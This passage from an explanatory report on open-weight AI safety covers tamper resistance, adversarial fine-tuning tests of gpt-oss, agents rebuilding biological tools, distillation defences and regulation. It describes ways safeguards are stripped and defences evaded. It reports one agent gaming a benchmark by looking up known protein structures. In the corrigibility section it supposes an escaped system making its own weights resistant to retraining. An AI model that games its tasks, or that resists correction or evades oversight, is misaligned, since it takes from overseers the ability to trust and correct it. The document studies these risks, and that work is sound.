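The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, which also included Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. But on most of OpenAI's tests,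 at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

Training for hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which narrow extra training did little to fix.

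The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Since the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would add only a little risk.

The comparison with other open models may exaggerate that added risk, since OpenAI didn't give those models the same fine-tuning. But a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI used fairly simple agent software and small training datasets, and didn't try restoring the dangerous text that filtering had removed before pretraining. Agent software has also improved since then. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues had proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures at a level of ability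 somewhat below the one they consider dangerous.

Judging each release against what is already available also has a weakness. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large step. They expect that even small open models may eventually pass the "High" threshold.

The test also gives a little evidence on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Reducing the data on a subject evidently limits a model's ability in it much less than removing the data, which O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

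It isn't clear whether any developer has repeated the full test for a later open-weight release. Casper and colleagues knew of none as of March 2026. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, but Anthropic is a competitor of the model's developer, and the weights were already public. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before open release, and that developers should also consider other alterations, such as merging the model with another one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

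### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but keep the code and weights private. If a coding agent can rebuild the tool from the paper, protecting the original weights doesn't stop others from getting the tool.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio. Each agent got the training data, 12 hours on one modest graphics chip and either the abstract or the full paper. The agents had no internet access and could choose any design. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, have open weights. Claude Fable 5 refused the task.

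The three tools are ProteinMPNN, which designs amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and a commercial tool for designing molecules, which the researchers don't name. Only the commercial tool has private code and weights. The table gives the average score over three attempts, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure.

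| Agent's model | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Commercial tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 100.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 99.9 | 18.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result on RFdiffusion3 is invalid because its program looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. One attempt by Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent, but nearly all its proteins were made of simple helices, without the flat sheets found in almost all of the original tool's output. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count none of the attempts as a clear success. The time limit may have been the obstacle, since the original training code also scored zero when they ran it for 12 hours.

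An attempt cost only $13 to $31 on average, including the agent and the chip, but each success has a weakness. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and in 17 of 24 attempts an automated check found signs that the agents had remembered details of it. There was much less sign of this with the commercial tool, but its measure was easy to do well on. It was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which doesn't show whether any would be useful.

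The agents also received the data the original developers had used. Someone trying to rebuild a dangerous tool might have to find or produce the data themselves, so keeping data private may protect a tool better than keeping code private. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more work on controlling access to data. But much of the relevant data is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues found with viral proteins.

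### Learning from a stronger model's answers

An attacker who can't get the original data may be able to use distillation instead, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers and any visible reasoning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that learning from a larger model's detailed explanations improved a small model about as much as using 10 times the training compute would have, at about 2.5 percent of the original training cost.

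The method could restore an ability that a developer filtered out of an open model, if a stronger model has that ability and will demonstrate it. A stronger model that refuses dangerous questions provides few useful examples, but an attacker can use an open-weight model that someone has already modified to stop refusing.

Developers of closed models have a commercial reason to prevent copying, and several research teams have tried to make answers useful to customers but bad as training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions:

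$$Acc(S_{clean}) - Acc(S_{R}) > \delta, \qquad Acc(T) - Acc(T_{R}) \le \epsilon.$$

$Acc$ is accuracy, $S_{clean}$ is a student trained on ordinary answers, and $S_R$ is a student trained on rewritten answers. $T$ and $T_R$ are the teacher before and after the rewriting. The rewriting should greatly reduce the student's accuracy while barely reducing the teacher's.

Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher chooses each word. The developer uses a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate $\Delta(y)$, the harm that training on the word $y$ would do to a student's performance. The teacher then picks words with probability

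$$p(y) \propto p_T(y)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)},$$

where $p_T(y)$ is its ordinary probability, $\tau$ controls randomness and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.5, but only the first would harm a student, with $\Delta = 1$. If $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the teacher now picks the first word 73 percent of the time.

The defence also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent, the student's fell by about 40 percent and ended below that of a model that had never trained on the answers. Making the teacher more random by the ordinary method, with the same loss of accuracy, barely affected the student. This shows that the defence does more than add randomness, but few customers would accept such a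 large drop in the teacher's accuracy.

Other methods try to avoid making answers worse for ordinary customers. *DOGe* (2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer, so that its final answers stay correct but the reasoning leading up to them becomes hard to learn from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the answer only when there are signs that someone is copying the model. A copier whose questions look ordinary would presumably still get unaltered answers.

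Tests of these defences have often used a weak opponent, as early tests of tamper resistance did. *DistillGuard* (2026) deliberately uses the simplest opponent, which asks each question once and trains on every answer. A defence that fails this test will also fail against a more careful opponent, but passing is only weak evidence that a defence works. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that a real copier can discard suspicious answers and concentrate on the most instructive ones. Answers from antidistillation sampling often contain recurring noise, which may make them easier to spot.

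All these methods also assume that the developer controls how the teacher answers. With an open-weight teacher, the attacker can run the model without antidistillation sampling or the switch in style. A change to the last layer, as in *DOGe*, would remain in the published weights, but the attacker might be able to undo it by fine-tuning that layer.

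## Is being hard to extend a safety asset?

A limit on a model's abilities is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, even though attackers have many ways around it. The evidence so far suggests that such limits help most against people with little skill, and only until an equally capable model without the limit becomes available.

Supporters can claim that a limit on extending a system's capabilities makes misuse slower and more expensive, reduces the danger from stolen or published weights, keeps safety test results valid for longer, and could slow down an AI system that helps to improve itself.

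### Cost and delay

Few people who want to do serious harm know how to fine-tune a model. If they download one that lacks the knowledge they want, they have to find training data, rent chips and work out whether the training succeeded. They may fail, give up or attract attention at each step. The skill and effort required deter people far more than the cost, which was less than $100 of computation in published experiments that recovered filtered knowledge.

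This assumes that everyone has to restore the knowledge themselves, but one person could do it and upload a copy for everyone else to use. Ready-made altered models already cause harm in image generation, where, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fewer hobbyists would probably want to restore dangerous biology knowledge, so a copy that has it might take longer to appear.

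The claim also assumes that most of the danger comes from unskilled people. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had disrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. The hard part of assembling the training data is knowing which papers to collect, and a trained biologist knows that. Many biologists can't train a language model, but a coding agent could help them. Anthropic could count only the people it detected on its own service, so these cases don't show how many would-be attackers are scientists.

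### Stolen and leaked weights

A capability limit built into a model's weights remains in a stolen copy, unlike the developer's filters and account checks, so it should make the copy less dangerous.

How much this helps depends on who steals the model. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls on them to plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group could easily afford to restore a missing subject, and a government would have even less trouble. Even at $80,000, the top of the rough estimate for a filtered model with 300 billion weights, recovery would add less than a tenth to a €1 million budget.

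A limit should do more good after an accidental leak, when the file may reach thousands of people who played no part in obtaining it. The limit helps only if the leaked version is the limited one, not a full version kept for vetted users.

### How long a safety test stays valid

A safety test measures a model as it was when tested. Later fine-tuning can make the result outdated, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that the fine-tuning happened. If a model is slow to regain an ability, the developer can make a claim that stays true for longer, such as "nobody with less than $1,000 can make this model useful for designing a virus".

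That claim is only about changes to the weights. The *Code of Practice* requires developers to update their safety report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, access to new tools, or more computation at the time of use. The last two can greatly improve a model without retraining it. The developer would therefore still have to repeat the tests as tools and agent software improved, though it might have less to fear from fine-tuning.

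Tamper resistance can also make the first test less reliable, because it may block the fine-tuning that testers use to look for hidden abilities.

### A system that improves itself

An AI system that does research for its developer may work on its own next version. If its weights are hard to train further, each round of improvement should take longer, which would give people more time to notice if something has gone wrong.

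A system inside a company with plenty of chips could avoid the delay by training a successor from random weights. The claim is more convincing for a copy that has escaped its developer's control and has to rent computers. It probably couldn't afford to pretrain a leading model, so fine-tuning may be the only training it can do. But it could download an open model and improve that, or write better software to run itself.

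It would also be hard to withhold the ability to do AI research. Published experiments have mostly tried to withhold dangerous knowledge or willingness to comply with harmful requests. AI research relies on programming, mathematics and judgement about experiments, and few customers would want a model without those skills. SpecDef avoids this problem by obstructing all fine-tuning, but a system capable of AI research might well know how to remove the obstruction.

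### False confidence

A weak defence can do harm if people rely on it. Suppose a company would have kept a model private, but publishes it because it passed a tamper-resistance test. If the defence then fails, the public has a dangerous model it would not otherwise have had. This is a realistic worry because several defences did well in their inventors' tests but badly in independent ones.

In work published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Murphy and colleagues propose that, until somebody finds safeguards that last, companies and policymakers should treat releasing any model that users can fine-tune as also releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything.

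A company that follows this rule can't be misled by a weak defence, but it also gets no credit for a strong one, so it has less reason to pay for protection. Casper and colleagues think private companies already have limited incentives to develop such safeguards. A compromise, much like the safe ratings that Qi and colleagues recommend, would credit a defence only with resisting the largest attack that independent testers have tried without success. Most current defences would get almost no credit under this scheme.

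### Knowledge that doctors and defenders need

A model without information about how viruses evade the immune system is also of little use to someone designing a vaccine. The problem is worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders both start by looking for weaknesses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

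One answer is to give the full model only to people the developer has vetted. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for restricting the most capable biological AI tools to trusted researchers. His main concern was researchers working for Russia, China and North Korea, whose governments could probably also afford to remove a limit from an open model.

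Vetting suits developers that host their own models. A hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep patient records on its own computers would lose that advantage if it had to send questions about the missing subject to an outside service. Researchers at small or foreign institutions may also find it harder to pass the checks.

A legitimate laboratory can restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject as easily as an attacker can, so weak protection also does less harm to honest users. But many hospitals don't have an engineer who could do it, and some wouldn't use an unlocked copy from an anonymous uploader.

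### When an unrestricted model is already available

Limiting one model does little if people can get a comparable model without the limit. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, says this gap is closing rapidly and finds that safety practices differ significantly between developers and between jurisdictions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers credit China's embrace of open models with narrowing the country's gap with the United States. A developer who leaves dangerous biology knowledge out of a model may therefore gain only months before someone in another country releases an equally good model that includes it.

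Protection therefore matters most for the strongest open model. If that model is unprotected, protecting a weaker one achieves almost nothing. An agreement among the leading open developers could make the benefit last much longer, and there are few enough of them that an agreement is possible. But a single developer who refused to join could undo that benefit.

The *Code of Practice* exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one already available for download. This makes sense if theft is the only concern, because nobody needs to steal a model worse than one they can get for free. But the exemption doesn't specify how to compare a strong model that lacks virology knowledge with a weaker one that has it. If filtering out such knowledge became common among open models, a developer might be exempt from securing a less capable model that still contained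 it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a narrower test of what is already available. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can't use this exclusion merely because another company's AI gives the same answer.

### An illustrative calculation

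A simple formula shows how these considerations interact. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The net benefit of protecting a model is

$$B = s\,H\,m_b - U\,c\,m_c.$$

$H$ is the expected harm people would cause each month with the unprotected model, $s$ is the share of that harm the protection prevents, and $m_b$ is the number of months the protection works. $U$ is the number of legitimate users who need the missing subject, $c$ is what each of them loses per month, and $m_c$ is the number of months that loss lasts.

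Suppose the expected harm from misuse of a model is $10 million a month. The protection deters 30 percent of would-be misusers, who would have caused 30 percent of the harm. After nine months, an equally good unrestricted model appears. Until then, the protection costs 20,000 doctors and biologists $100 each a month. It therefore prevents $27 million of expected harm and costs legitimate users $18 million, for a net benefit of $9 million.

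The table shows what happens when one assumption changes, in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| An unlocked copy spreads after one month, but honest users avoid it | 3 | 18 | −15 |
| The people deterred would have caused only 5 percent of the harm | 4.5 | 18 | −13.5 |
| A narrower limit costs each user $10 a month | 27 | 1.8 | 25.2 |
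| The developer trusts the protection and publishes three months early | 27 | 39 | −12 |

In the last row, the extra $21 million is the harm done in those three months by people the protection doesn't deter. The calculation leaves out what honest users gain from getting the model sooner.

If the protection lasts as long as the inconvenience to honest users, its duration doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. With these figures, it has to prevent more than 20 percent of the harm to be worthwhile. The number of people deterred is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, because those who give up most easily are probably also the least likely to succeed.

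The result depends even more on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. An expected harm of $10 million a month could mean a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the protection would be worthwhile in every row of the table, but at 1 in a million, only the narrower limit would be worthwhile.

### Repairing a model that resists change

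Developers need to be able to correct a model when they find a fault. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Making a model's weights hard to change could make some faults hard to fix.

The *Code of Practice* recognises both sides of this conflict. Its list of possible sources of large-scale risk includes both "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and a model's harmful resistance to having its goals changed. It describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Resistance to changing goals usually refers to behaviour, such as a system deceiving the people trying to retrain it. A tamper-resistant network needn't behave that way, but it may be just as hard to repair.

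How much a defence hinders repairs depends on the method. SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, including repairs. TAR and SEAM are designed to obstruct only harmful training, but some repairs require the same data as an attack. Suppose a model protected by TAR gives hospital staff dangerously wrong advice about handling virus samples. Correcting it may require training on virology, which the defence obstructs. Data filtering hinders repairs less, because a filtered model should still learn other subjects normally.

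The original developer can still fix faults by keeping an unprotected copy, repairing it, applying the protection again and publishing the result. This takes time and money but is feasible. Outsiders are worse off. A hospital that finds a fault in an open model may have to wait for the original developer, which may no longer maintain the model.

A backup is less useful if people lose control of the system that is running. A system trying to keep its goals could in principle apply such a defence to its own weights, and SpecDef, for one, can take only seconds to apply. People who regained access could still delete the system and might be able to undo the defence, but the system would be harder to retrain.

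A defence built into a model's weights works the same way against a developer as against a thief, because the same data and settings produce the same gradients for both. A cryptographic lock could distinguish the owner from everyone else, but the methods with strong guarantees are still far too slow for large models.

### Who favours what

Supporters of open release emphasise its benefits for research and for spreading power more widely. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose open weights let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is written from the perspective of someone who worries most about AI taking over. It argues that, all else equal, open models can reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. The author weighs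 this against the help such models could give to people making weapons.

Tamper resistance could help supporters of open release by making it acceptable to publish more capable models. But a defence that also stopped researchers from fine-tuning those models would remove part of the reason for publishing them.

Casper and colleagues want a balance of open and closed models. They think some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards. They also think keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power. They consider each technical safeguard imperfect but expect several together to reduce risk substantially. They think it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

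FAR.AI's researchers are more worried about releases happening now. Murphy and colleagues call the need for tamper-resistant safeguards urgent, and the evil-twin rule is meant to apply until such safeguards exist. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, and Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI co-wrote both papers.

Some critics doubt that tamper resistance addresses the main problem. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, points out that many developers of open models have built in few significant guardrails. Making safeguards more durable won't help if developers don't add any.

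The UK AI Security Institute has contributed mainly through research. Casper and colleagues' paper has four authors from the institute. It cites a 2025 overview by the institute of data filtering, tamper-resistant training, tests under tampering, staged release and ways of tracing models. Casper and colleagues agree with the overview that managing the risks takes a combination of approaches. The institute's staff also worked on the study of filtered protein models, in which lost capabilities could be recovered with few resources, a reason not to rely on filtering alone.

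According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), risk teams at the institute and its US counterpart now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

### What developers do

Developers of open models have shown little sign of using tamper-resistant training. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI companies. Seven had released the weights of at least one model: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the released models it listed.

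Casper and colleagues found a similar result when they read the technical reports on ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, though some of these passages were about later stages of training, not filtering before pretraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may use methods they don't report, so these counts are only indirect evidence of what they do.

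It is unclear whether any major open model released in 2026 differs. The safeguards of at least one, GLM-5.3, didn't last. Its developer, Z.ai, has since helped produce a framework that calls for worst-case testing before open release, but testing a model under attack doesn't in itself make the model more resistant.

Developers have understandably not adopted these methods, which damage general ability and have done poorly in independent tests. A developer also bears the drawbacks of protecting a model, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

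### Rules on changing a released model

The EU comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Under the *Code of Practice*, developers of the most capable general-purpose models commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. The required robustness depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The code doesn't set a minimum number of training steps or a minimum cost for an attack.

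The code also comes close to the evil-twin rule. When developers assess a risk, they generally have to consider every version of a model that contributes to that risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. They also have to use fine-tuning and other methods to test models at least as well as likely misusers could. A developer could therefore meet the code's requirements by showing that even an unprotected version poses an acceptable risk.

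Most people who alter a model have no such duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal obligations, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack used about 0.06 percent, roughly 600 times less than the threshold. Even above the threshold, the new provider's obligations cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules. If the original developer fine-tunes the model further, it remains the same model for legal purposes.

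The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to recall models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could stop a company from offering a model but couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

US state laws focus mainly on disclosure. A California act passed in 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a model, and they must report incidents in which unauthorised changes to the weights lead to death or injury. The act's rules on safety plans and reports don't require developers to make weights resistant to tampering.

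An earlier California bill, which never became law, would have required more. Under one version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, developers would have had to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, taking into account possible changes after training.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses almost the same definition as California's act. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that amendments in March 2026 removed both a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a clause that covered models distilled from frontier models. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

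Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts fine-tuning as California's act does and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed the law's rules on safety plans and disclosure. Those rules don't include a standard for tamper resistance.

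Incident reporting is difficult when the developer can't see what has happened to its model. The governor's memo on New York's original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to explain in its report what it doesn't know about the incident if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.
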